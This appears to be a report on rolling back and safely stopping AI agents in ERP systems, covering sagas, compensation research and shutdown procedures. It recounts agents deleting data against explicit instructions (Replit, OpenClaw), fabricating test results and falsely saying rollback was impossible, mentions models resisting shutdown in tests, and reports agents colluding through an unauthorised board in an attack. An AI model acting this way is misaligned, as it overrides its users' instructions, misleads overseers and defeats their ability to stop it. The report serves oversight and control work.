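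An earlier New York case, which the court discussed, is closer to everyday ERP work. A company told its bank to repay a loan that was due, then changed its mind and told the bank to pay someone else. The bank mistakenly followed the first instruction and sent the lender nearly $2 million, which the lender was allowed to keep. An agent could make a similar error by releasing a payment that a manager had decided to hold. Under a rule like New York's, the company might find it harder to recover money it owed than money sent to a stranger.

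Citibank's mistake wasn't unique. A Dickinson lawyer who worked on a brief supporting Citibank counted five publicly reported mistaken transfers since 2014, each of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). Most companies will never send such sums by accident, but they also depend on the recipient to return a mistaken payment and may be less able to afford a two-year lawsuit.

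### Messages and prices

An agent can also cause lasting damage without touching the ledger or sending money. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* retells two cases that Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, described to Bloomberg. She didn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check the details, and Teramind sells employee-monitoring software. The account also doesn't establish whether either AI tool worked through an ERP system.

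In the first case, an employee at a large US retailer used AI to automate e-mails to customers. Because of a mistake in the instructions, the AI sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. Thousands of service requests followed. The retailer could send a correction, but some customers might miss it or already have bought the product elsewhere.

In the second case, a marketing employee at a US consumer electronics maker used AI to set and publish prices, and a mistake in the prompt put a flagship device on sale at 85 per cent off. The price stayed up for three hours and drew more than 700 orders. Correcting the price was simple, but customer-service staff spent weeks dealing with those orders. Entrepreneur doesn't report whether the company honoured them. On a $1,000 device, doing so would have meant giving up $850 per order, or at least $595,000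 in total.

A company can't always withdraw what its software has told a customer. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted bereavement fare after his flight. The airline refused his claim, but a Canadian tribunal held it liable for the chatbot's mistake.

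## How can an agent's work be rolled back?

Rollback means returning business records to an acceptable earlier state. A company can cancel an unfinished database transaction, restore a backup, or carry out a compensating action for each step the agent took. A transaction has usually finished by the time anyone notices a mistake, and restoring a backup also removes other people's work since the backup. Compensating actions suit agents' mistakes better, but they often need the cooperation of a supplier or a bank. Researchers have built several systems that undo agents' actions, and have tested some of them on tasks such as flight bookings and factory schedules. There seem to be no published results from a live ERP system.

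### Restoring the agent doesn't repair the records

Software teams also use "rollback" to mean returning to an earlier version of the agent itself. Suppose the manufacturer in the pack-size example finds that new instructions made the agent misread price lists. Restoring the previous instructions may prevent more mistakes, but the 40 material records still show a pack size of 1 and the suppliers still have the orders. Someone has to make sure the agent has stopped, then correct the records and orders separately.

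Restoring an agent in the middle of a job can even cause a new error. Many agent programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's working state, so that it can resume after a crash:

1. At 10:00 the program saves a checkpoint. The agent is about to pay the bearing supplier €4,800.
2. At 10:02 the bank makes the payment.
3. At 10:03 the agent's server crashes.
4. At 10:05 the program restores the 10:00 checkpoint, which contains no trace of the payment, and the agent pays again.

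A request key would prevent the second payment only if the program had stored the key somewhere that survived the crash.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long agent tasks, reports that several works from 2026 found the same problem. One identified five ways checkpoints can go wrong across five agent frameworks and demonstrated a double payment. Restoring a checkpoint is safer if the program separately records which actions have already taken effect outside the program.

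### Transactions last only seconds

A database transaction is a group of changes that the database saves either completely or not at all. For example, when a clerk posts the receipt of 400 bearings, the ERP system has to change both the stock and the ledger:

1. The database opens a transaction and locks the records it needs.
2. It raises the stock from 150 to 550 bearings and keeps the old number in a log.
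3. It adds €4,800 to the value of the stock and to the liability for goods without an invoice.
4. It commits the transaction, which makes the changes permanent and releases the locks.

If the server fails after the second step, the database uses the log to restore the stock count to 150, so the company never ends up with 400 extra bearings on record and no matching ledger entry.

A database can roll back a transaction only before it commits, so it can't undo a goods receipt the morning after an agent posts it. Rollback also doesn't detect the error when an agent enters a delivery of 40 units as 400.

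A company could keep the agent's database transaction open until a person has checked the result. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes this option in an early design for undoing agents' actions. The reviewer can then cancel reliably, but other users may have to wait for the locked records. The wait might be acceptable for a customer's address, but not for the record for a bearing that production, purchasing and the warehouse all need that morning.

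Database researchers faced this problem long before AI agents. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) explains that long transactions delay shorter ones and can cause deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for a record that the other has locked. According to an analysis the paper cites, deadlock frequency grows with the fourth power of the number of records a transaction uses, so doubling the number makes deadlocks 16 times as frequent. Keeping a single transaction open for a whole purchase, which can take weeks, would therefore be impractical.

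### Backups also remove valid work

A backup or snapshot is a copy of data from a particular moment. Suppose the manufacturer makes a backup on Sunday night, the agent changes the 40 pack sizes on Monday morning, and someone discovers the error on Tuesday at noon. Restoring the whole ERP system from the backup would correct the pack sizes, but it would also cause new problems:

- Every document that staff had posted since Sunday would disappear, and they would have to enter the valid ones again.
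- The 40 orders would disappear from the ERP system, but any supplier that had received one could still deliver the goods.
- Monday's payments would disappear from the ledger. The invoices would look unpaid again, and the next payment run could pay them twice.

Staff would do better to load the backup onto a separate computer, look up the 40 old pack sizes and copy only those into the live system. Before copying each one, they should check that the live value is still the one the agent entered. If a supplier has since changed to cases of 24 and a buyer has updated the record, copying back the old value of 12 would create another error.

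Snapshots can also be much smaller than a full backup. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an agent system for personal computers that copies a file just before the agent overwrites or deletes it. A user can then restore that file without losing other work. By default, the system keeps 100 snapshots for up to 30 days, so if an agent overwrote 300 files, the system could delete the earliest copies before anyone noticed.

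The system blocked 98.9 per cent of 280 simulated attacks in its default configuration, but that figure doesn't measure how well it restores files after a mistake. Fokou acknowledges that snapshots can't reverse sent e-mails or actions in other companies' systems, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions.

### How a saga works

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed dividing a long transaction into short ones that each commit immediately, and giving each step a compensating action. They called the whole sequence a saga. If T stands for a step and C for its compensating action, a saga of n steps should end in one of two ways:

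T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, if it has to stop after step j,

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Either every step succeeds, or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. The purchase of bearings could look like this:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send the order for 400 bearings | Cancel the order with the supplier's consent |
| 2 | Post the goods receipt | Return the bearings and reverse the receipt |
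| 3 | Post the €4,800 invoice | Cancel the invoice |
| 4 | Pay the supplier | Ask for the money back |

Suppose the bank rejects the payment because the supplier has closed its account. No money has moved, so step 4 needs no compensating action. The software cancels the invoice, then arranges the return of the bearings and reverses the receipt, then cancels the order. It works backwards because later documents depend on earlier ones.

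A compensating action should reverse the change rather than restore the old number. If the warehouse had 150 bearings before the delivery and 550 after it, and production has since used 100 of the older ones, 450 remain. Returning the delivery should reduce the stock by 400, leaving 50. Restoring the original 150 would count 100 bearings that have already been used.

This saga restores the records properly but makes little business sense. The company needs the bearings, so a buyer would normally ask for the supplier's new account number and pay. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this forward recovery, in which the system keeps the completed steps and finishes the rest. A failed payment shouldn't automatically trigger a complete rollback, though a rollback would make sense if, for example, the treasurer stopped the payment because another department had already bought the same bearings.

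The software also has to confirm that the payment failed. If the bank paid but its reply got lost, running the first three compensating actions would send back goods that the company had already paid for.

### When compensation fails

A company cannot compensate for some actions on its own, such as sending an order to a supplier. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which actions a company can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. Carrying out such actions as late as possible also helps. For example, an agent should check the price, quantity and budget before it sends the order.

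A compensating action can also fail. Suppose the software cancels the invoice but can't reverse the goods receipt because the accounting period has closed. The saga then can't finish or return to its starting point. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing an alternative method or asking a programmer to correct the fault and restart the process. They admit that relying on a person is inelegant, but consider it practical because the unfinished saga doesn't lock any records.

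Other people can therefore keep working, but they may act on a purchase that is only half undone. For example, an accountant might see the receipt without an invoice and ask the supplier to send the invoice again. The ERP system should clearly mark the purchase as under repair.

The problem can also start before the rollback, because others can see and act on each step of a saga as soon as it commits. If production has already used 100 of the 400 new bearings, the company can return only 300 and still owes €1,200 for the 100 it used. Rollback is harder when several agents work at once, since cancelling one agent's order may leave another agent's production plan without materials.

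A more basic limitation for AI agents is that a saga normally starts compensating only when a step fails or someone stops the process. In the pack-size example, the system accepted every change and every order, so a saga would not have undone anything until a person or another program detected the error.

### Asking a model to find the undo action

A developer can specify that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight", but doing this for every action is hard when an agent may use hundreds of tools. GoEX therefore lets a language model suggest the reverse action when the developer hasn't supplied one. GoEX stores the suggestion, records whether it worked and uses that information next time. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once.

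Even one mistaken rollback could be serious in an ERP system. For example, an agent might try to undo a goods receipt for bearings with a goods issue, which records materials leaving stock for use. The stock quantity would look right, but the ledger would show that the company had used the bearings and still owed the supplier for them.

For database changes, GoEX can test the suggested reversal on a miniature database that the model creates. The test is sensible, but it may miss conditions that make ERP corrections difficult, such as a closed period or a paid invoice. Patil and colleagues present a design rather than a trial, so they don't report how often the reversal works.

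The GoEX paper argues that people can often check the result of an action more easily than they can check the action beforehand. That is reasonable for an internal draft that someone can delete. The paper accepts that checking the process may be better for an audit report, and the same seems true of a payment. For actions that nobody can undo, GoEX limits the agent's access so that, for example, an agent with a messaging task can't use the bank account.

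### Tests of automatic compensation

SagaLLM, which Edward Chang and Longling Geng introduced in 2025, applies sagas to language-model agents. The model plans a job and writes a program with a compensating action for each operation. If something goes wrong, the program runs the compensating actions in reverse order and may make a new plan.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe a different method, developed at the software company WSO2 and the University of Stuttgart. The agent doesn't need a complete plan, because separate software keeps track of what it does:

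1. The software records each tool call as pending before making it, then saves the result.
2. If a call fails, the software retries it when the fault looks temporary, and otherwise looks for an alternative.
3. If neither works, it goes backwards through the log, finds a compensating action for each completed call and runs it.
4. It gives the agent a report of what it has undone.

The log lets the software undo an action without relying on the agent's memory. For example, it can cancel a flight using the confirmation number from the saved booking.

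Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with ordinary agents in three situations that the instructions hadn't mentioned. They ran each test three times with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Situation | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent told to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
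| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight test most closely resembles undoing a purchase. The agent booked flights for three people one at a time. The test made the third booking fail, and the agent had to cancel the first two to succeed. Even RAC failed one of its three runs, and this task is much simpler than reversing a paid invoice.

Using a stronger model, GPT-5.4, didn't solve the problem. The ordinary agents handled the permanent breakdown in every run, but all four methods failed every run of the flight test. Perera and colleagues suspect the model invented information and say they need more results before drawing firm conclusions. With only three runs per test, even the difference between RAC and SagaLLM on the flight bookings could be due to chance.

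The comparison may also be unfair to SagaLLM. Its published code didn't run properly and its developers didn't reply to Perera and colleagues, who then tested a version they had modified themselves. They also designed RAC and the three extra situations.

One of their findings is still a useful warning. With its limits removed, SagaLLM made new plans ten times and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations in the permanent-breakdown test before giving up. In an ERP system, an unnecessary compensation could cancel an order that the factory needs. A company should therefore limit how many actions an agent can undo as well as how many it can take.

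RAC did better on an existing set of simulated customer-service tasks. It succeeded in 97 per cent of airline tasks, 100 per cent of retail tasks and 99 per cent of telecom tasks, compared with 82, 90 and 45 per cent for an ordinary agent. SagaLLM's results were similar to RAC's. However, an agent could also succeed by declining a task without leaving unwanted changes, so these figures don't measure how often rollback worked.

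RAC is particularly weak when an agent acts outside the company. If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no lasting effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule so that harmless actions such as printing wouldn't cause errors. But there is also no tool to unsend an e-mail telling a supplier to start production, so RAC would treat the e-mail as needing no repair.

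### How newer systems treat outside effects

Rollback is still uncommon in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of the 435 works it classified, or about 6 per cent.

Some newer designs let an agent undo more of its work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Planarian, which takes snapshots of local data and records a compensating action for each remote change. During a rollback, Planarian restores the snapshot and runs those actions. This could undo both a changed spreadsheet and a reservation in another system, if that system accepts the cancellation.

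*POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, in which a separate agent keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them if a severity measure shows that the situation has worsened. *POLAR* objects that people can inspect the actual rollback path only after the agent has acted. This is a serious drawback for an ERP system, because an accountant would want to know beforehand whether a correction needs an open accounting period or a supplier's consent.

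Other designs put more effort into preventing or recording outside effects:

| Design | What happens to an outside action |
|---|---|
| An outbox, described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* | The action waits for a final check. The software rejects it if it's out of date, and otherwise sends it in a way that makes retries safe |
| *Agent libOS* (2026) | The software records what happened and what kind of rollback is possible, but doesn't undo the action |
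| *Agentic Transaction* (2026) | The job counts as complete only if it meets set conditions. Otherwise, the system should roll back or compensate for its effects |

With an outbox, the company could have deleted the 40 wrong orders from the queue if a check on their total value had found the excess in time.

*Agent libOS* also requires separate permission for any compensating action, which makes sense because undoing an action can be as risky as taking it. An agent with permission to order bearings shouldn't automatically have permission to cancel orders or request refunds. But the company must then make sure someone with the necessary permission is available when a repair is urgent.

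### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Replit's agent, working outside any ERP system, deleted a customer's database. Vanlightly's *Remediation* retells the case from the social-media posts of the customer, Jason Lemkin. Lemkin had announced a code freeze and told the agent not to touch anything. After the deletion, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered his data.

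*Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) reports, also second-hand, that the agent had received instructions in capital letters 11 times, and that it created 4,000 fictional users and false test results. The false data matters for recovery because a person who checked only whether the database contained users, or whether the tests had passed, could have concluded that everything was fine.

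Navneet and Chandra partly blame how people had set up the system. An experimental tool had direct access to live data, and nobody had to approve a critical operation. If the agent had worked on a separate test copy, deleting that copy would have been a nuisance rather than a threat to the business.

Vanlightly also describes how Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, lost a user's files. The user asked it to move them into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and its attempts to move the files deleted them one by one. When the user asked it to undo the operation, it looked for the files in a folder that had never existed.

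An agent that misunderstands what it has done can't reliably reverse it, because the reversal would be based on the same misunderstanding. Vanlightly therefore recommends keeping recovery tools and records outside the agent, so that people can use them even when the agent's explanation of what it did is wrong.

### What to record before the agent writes

A company can repair a mistake much more easily if it has recorded the right information beforehand. For the pack-size error, it would need roughly the following:

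| Record | Example | Use in the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Old value, new value and time | Pack size changed from 12 to 1 on Monday at 09:04 | Shows what to restore and whether anyone has changed it since |
| Agent, version and job number | Purchasing agent, version 14, job 8812 | Finds the other changes from the same job |
| Instruction and source document | "Update pack sizes", supplier price list | Shows where the mistake began |
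| Request key and resulting document number | Key and number of each purchase order | Shows whether an action happened and which document to correct |
| Information sent outside the company | Order sent to the supplier on Tuesday at 02:10 | Shows whom to contact |
| Compensating action and its time limit | Ask the supplier to reduce the order before it ships | Shows what staff can do and how quickly they must act |

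The software should save the planned action before sending it and add the result afterwards. If it records a payment only after the bank replies, a crash could leave no record of that payment. Staff who find an entry marked "pending" at least know to ask the bank what happened.

These records should also link each action to the information that led to it, as *Always-On Agents* recommends. In the pack-size example, staff could then find every order that used one of the 40 wrong records. Without such links, they would have to search all recent orders and might miss a few.

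The agent shouldn't be able to edit or delete these records. PARALLAX, for example, prevents the agent from changing the snapshots. An ERP system's change log can provide much of the information, but staff should check that it covers the relevant fields and keeps old values long enough.

The company also needs to keep the tools for the repair. Garcia-Molina and Salem point out that after a crash, a system can't run a compensating action if it has lost the program for it. An ERP agent could have a similar problem cancelling an order from May if the company replaced its connection to the supplier's ordering system in June.

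With these records, staff could find every change made by job 8812 and restore the previous pack size wherever the agent's value was still in place. They could then deal with the orders that resulted from the agent's changes.

### Assessing a product that promises "undo"

A vendor could use "undo" to mean very different things: restoring the agent's memory, recovering a file, reversing a ledger entry or getting a supplier to cancel an order. A product could do the first three perfectly and still leave the company with a large delivery of materials it doesn't want.

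Perera and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that RAC ensures agents won't leave a system in an inconsistent state, because it didn't do so reliably in their own flight-booking test. The software may still be useful, particularly if developers specify the compensating actions themselves, but these results don't justify giving an agent more freedom to make payments.

Before buying such a product, a company could try it on a copy of its ERP system. The test should include an invoice the company has already paid, a delivery that production has partly used, an entry in a closed period and a supplier that refuses to cancel an order. Staff should also make one compensating action fail halfway through. They can then compare the product's report with the actual stock, ledger and outside commitments, and check whether the report clearly lists what a person still has to repair.

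## Why can an attempt to stop an agent fail?

Switching off an AI agent may stop only part of what it started, because much of its work soon passes to other systems. Some of it waits in queues, some runs as jobs in the ERP system, and some has already gone to the bank. A stop is safe if no further action occurs afterwards and staff know the state of unfinished work. An attempt can fail because nobody notices the error, nobody on duty has the authority to act, the agent keeps running, other systems keep carrying out its earlier instructions, or the halt itself harms the business.

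There seems to be no public account of a failed attempt to stop an agent in a live ERP system. The best-documented precedent is a 2012 trading failure that involved no AI, and the best-known case with an AI agent involved one person's e-mail.

### A late stop and a full queue

An agent posts 30 supplier invoices a minute. At 10:00 it starts misreading a new invoice layout and enters the tax twice. It prepares documents faster than the ERP system accepts them, so the rest wait in a queue. When someone stops the agent at 10:15, it has posted 450 wrong documents and another 200 are waiting. Unless someone holds the queue, the ERP system will process those too, for a total of 650.

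The 15 minutes might break down like this:

| What happens | Time | Documents posted meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk notices the error | 10 minutes | 300 |
| The clerk finds someone who may stop the agent | 4 minutes | 120 |
| That person stops the agent | 1 minute | 30 |
| The queue empties | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 200 |

A stop button that took ten seconds instead of a minute to work would save 25 documents. Noticing the error five minutes sooner would save 150, and holding the queue would save 200.

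A stop can also come too late if staff have a long time to decide. Gulf News describes an OpenAI rule that, after a monitoring alert of the highest severity, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the invoice agent kept running for those 30 minutes, it could post another 900 documents. A finance department would do better to pause the agent before investigating, at least for work that can wait an hour.

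### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market and lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the 2013 legal order that sets out the findings of the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code for SMARS, but a technician missed one of the program's eight servers. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the counter that tracked when a customer's order was complete, so Power Peg would no longer stop at that point.

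When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders and kept sending them. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

Knight could have noticed the problem earlier. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring tool didn't display the limits, fell behind when trading was heavy and couldn't block orders.

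Staff then looked for the fault while the program was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers as well.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

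Disconnecting the program at once was a harder decision for Knight than it seems in hindsight. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, so disconnecting would have interrupted genuine customers' orders, and its staff didn't yet know the cause. A company therefore needs to decide beforehand when to disconnect a program. An accounts team that sees strange postings during the month-end close would face a similar choice, though usually with more time.

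Knight had also received a warning the previous year. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used weekend test data when real trading began and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't check whether its other systems could send wrong orders. A company would make the same mistake if it responded to an agent's tax error only by correcting the tax instructions.

### The OpenClaw agent that kept deleting

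In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main e-mail inbox. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent started deleting e-mails even though she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so.

*The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a post by Yue about an AI agent: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to run to the Mac mini, a small desktop computer, to stop it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* dates the post to 23 February and reports that the agent later apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again.

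The reports give the same main points, but they are all based on Yue's own posts. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 e-mails. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete e-mails despite commands to stop.

The agent most likely lost Yue's instruction. When a long job fills the space available for the model's working text, the agent's software replaces older text with a shorter version. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that Yue's large inbox triggered this process, called context compaction. The agent had worked well for weeks on a much smaller test inbox. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but she hadn't fully explained the failure. She had already deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed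 one.

A buyer who types "stop" into an ERP agent's chat window may not stop the agent. The message may be just text for the model to read, and the model may not read it until it has finished several more steps. Even a model that reads the message promptly may misunderstand it, for example by stopping the current order and continuing with the next. The company needs a way to stop the agent that works regardless of what the model does, such as blocking the agent's account.

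In researchers' tests, some models have acted to avoid being shut down. These tests use artificial situations to find out whether the behaviour is possible, so they don't show whether an agent that posts invoices in an ERP system would do this, or how often. A company can also fail to stop an agent that doesn't resist, as the queue of 200 invoices shows.

### What can survive a stop order

Between the model and the bank, an instruction can pass through several programs, and each may go on working after the previous one has stopped:

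| Layer | What a stop here can do | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Model session | End the model's current work | The surrounding software may start a new session and resume the job |
| Scheduler | Cancel future runs | A run that has already started |
| Sub-agents | Stop the agents that receive the order | Other agents that the main agent started |
| Queues | Hold requests that haven't reached the ERP system | Requests the ERP system has already accepted |
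| Credentials | Prevent new log-ins | Sessions that the agent opened earlier |
| ERP jobs | Cancel a planning run or payment run | Documents the job has already created |
| Bank interface | Block new payment files | Files the bank has already received |

Even in ordinary workflow software, a command to stop a process can leave some of its work running. Microsoft's *IDurableOrchestrationClient.TerminateAsync(String, String) Method* describes a command for ending a long automated process. The command joins a queue with the process's other operations, so it doesn't take effect immediately. It also doesn't stop tasks already in progress or smaller processes that the main one started.

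Temporal, another workflow product, has a similar gap. According to an answer in the user forum thread *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?*, the server ends a workflow at once but doesn't notify the programs doing the work, so they keep running their current tasks. If one of those tasks is posting an invoice, the control screen could show the process as ended before the ERP system receives the invoice.

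Neither product is an ERP system, and developers can add their own checks. But a company shouldn't assume a "terminated" label means nothing is happening. Microsoft's documentation gives a separate command for checking when the process has ended, though that command alone wouldn't find a smaller process that is still running.

Revoking an agent's credentials may not stop it immediately, because many systems issue temporary access tokens, which work like day passes. If the ERP system checks only a token's expiry time, cancelling the agent's password at 10:15 has no effect on a token that is valid until 11:00. In those 45 minutes, the agent could post 1,350 more documents. An administrator has to end open sessions as well, or the company can use tokens that last only a few minutes. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends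 such time-limited credentials so that agents don't run forever.

Companies may also not know how long it would take to revoke an agent's access. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests asking how long it would take to replace every credential and when the company last actually did so. Shared accounts make revocation harder, because it could also cut off others who use the same account, such as the warehouse.

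Jobs in the ERP system can act on an agent's mistake long after the agent has finished. In the pack-size example, stopping the agent on Monday afternoon, before that night's planning run, would not have prevented any of the 40 wrong orders. Someone would have had to correct the records or hold the planning run, which was separate from the agent and probably ran under a different account.

The bank's system is the last to handle a payment, and the company doesn't control it. Gulf News points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent. Staff have to ask the bank whether the payment is complete, pending or still possible to stop.

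### The UK's advice on pulling the plug

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unapproved actions. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. In earlier guidance, the NCSC told organisations to include agent failures and loss of control in their incident plans, according to the magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

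In its August advice, the NCSC says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt its agents immediately. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* explains that stopping the agent's own program may not be enough. The NCSC also recommends controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the model.

Cutting an agent off from its model prevents it from making new decisions, but the software around it may still send requests that the model has already written. Cutting the agent's network access stops those requests too, unless they have already reached a queue on another computer. In the invoice example, neither cut would stop the 200 documents, because they are already waiting at the ERP system.

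Network controls are also more useful for connected agents than for embedded ones. A company can block a connected agent at the boundary of its ERP system. An embedded agent often runs in the vendor's cloud, so the company depends on the controls that the vendor provides. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to shut off AI that is part of enterprise software. A company should settle this in its contract, because an administrator who has to open a support ticket to stop an agent doesn't really have the authority to stop it.

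For higher-risk uses, the NCSC wants named people or groups to be responsible for an agent and to monitor it in real time. It also suggests running early experiments during office hours and allowing night and weekend work only once the controls have proved effective. This is sensible for ERP agents, but planning and payment runs often happen at night for good reasons. A company could let the agent prepare its work during the day and have someone check the results before the nightly jobs start.

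The NCSC also warns that an agent may lose important constraints when its software compresses the text of a long job, which seems to be what happened to Yue. Critical instructions may therefore need repeating, but the NCSC tells organisations not to rely on instructions alone.

### A safe-stop procedure

For an agent that writes to an ERP system, a safe stop could follow this order:

1. **Block new writes.** An administrator removes the agent's permission to create or change records, but leaves its permission to read them. The ERP system then rejects new postings from the agent's account, whichever part of the agent's software sends them.
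2. **Hold the queues.** Staff pause the 200 waiting invoices and any job that would use the agent's output, such as that night's payment run. They shouldn't delete the invoices, because some may be correct and all of them help to explain the error.
3. **Revoke credentials.** Administrators cancel the agent's keys, end its open sessions and cut its connection to the model. They do the same for any sub-agents.
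4. **List unfinished work.** The list should include the held invoices, requests that never got a reply, half-completed purchases, scheduled jobs and payments that the bank hasn't confirmed.
5. **Reconcile.** Staff compare the agent's log with the documents in the ERP system and with the bank's records.
6. **Hand over to staff.** A named person takes responsibility for each open item, and clerks take over urgent work until the agent can resume.

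Revoking credentials first could leave the queue running, because the queue may log in to the ERP system through a different account. Staff therefore still need to hold the queue even if they block the agent's account. If enough people are available, they can carry out the first three steps at the same time.

Blocking an agent's writes can also cause problems when the block is lifted. Software that automatically retries failed requests may keep retrying them during the block, and they could all succeed at once when an administrator restores the agent's permission. Staff should clear these requests before lifting the block.

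Reconciling the agent's log with the ERP system matters because the log may be incomplete. Suppose the log shows 444 successful postings and six requests without a reply, while the ERP system contains all 450 documents. A clerk who entered those six invoices again would create six duplicates. Once staff know which documents exist, they can reverse or correct the wrong ones.

The company should also decide in advance who may restart the agent. Gulf News warns that restarting it before staff have checked unfinished transactions and scheduled work could let the original problem continue. A manager with a backlog of invoices should probably not approve the restart, since that manager has the strongest reason to hurry.

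### Testing the stop

A company can't know whether its procedure for stopping an agent works until someone tries it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes stand-down drills, in which the organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that the agent has ceased all activity and can no longer access any systems. The article argues that organisations should not give agents access to their systems until a drill has succeeded.

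It also recommends that organisations test agents as a group, citing an incident from July 2026. During internal security tests at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how ordinary business agents behave. But it does show that testing agents one at a time can miss what they can do as a group.

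A drill for stopping agents in an ERP system needs to cover queued invoices and scheduled payments as well as the agents. A company could use a copy of its ERP system, start an agent and two sub-agents, queue 200 test invoices, and schedule a payment run that sends its file to a dummy bank. Someone who doesn't normally run the agent would then give the order to stop. The most useful results would be the time from the order to the last posting, the number of documents created after the order, and whether staff could account for all 200 invoices.

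A successful drill is limited evidence that the company could stop an agent in a real incident. The test copy may lack some of the live system's connections, and staff who expect a drill will probably react faster than they would to a real incident at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The company should repeat the drill when it adds a new agent or changes a connection.

### When the halt harms the business

A company that processes 20,000 invoices a month receives about 950 every working day. If a clerk needs three minutes for each, six clerks can handle them. If the company kept only two clerks after introducing the agent, stopping the agent would leave more than 600 invoices a day unprocessed. The company would pay some suppliers late, and its accountants might not close the month on time.

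Managers who know this will be slow to stop the agent, so a company with no spare staff is also more likely to let an error continue. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the data-analytics company ThoughtSpot, argues that a general shutdown could do more damage than the original incident. It recommends revoking one agent's access to a particular system while everything else keeps running. This would work well for the invoice agent, but less well when several agents share an account or when nobody knows yet which one is at fault.

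A supplier can also halt an agent that is working properly. If it withdraws the language model the agent uses, every process that depends on that model may stop. Proposed US bills that would require developers to be able to shut down dangerous models have drawn attention to this risk. A supplier might also withdraw a model for commercial reasons. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that losing a model could disrupt business processes overnight.

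ITPro's experts recommend listing the models that important processes use, preparing a fallback for each process and avoiding dependence on one supplier. The models behind embedded agents may be difficult to list. An SAP customer, for example, may depend on Anthropic's Claude without having dealt with Anthropic.

Switching to another model is risky because the replacement might make more mistakes with the company's particular connection to its ERP system. In the Odoo tests, which model did better depended on how the agents connected. Unless staff had tested the replacement beforehand, they would discover any such problem in the middle of a disruption. For payments and payroll, clerks who still know how to do the work are often the safer fallback.

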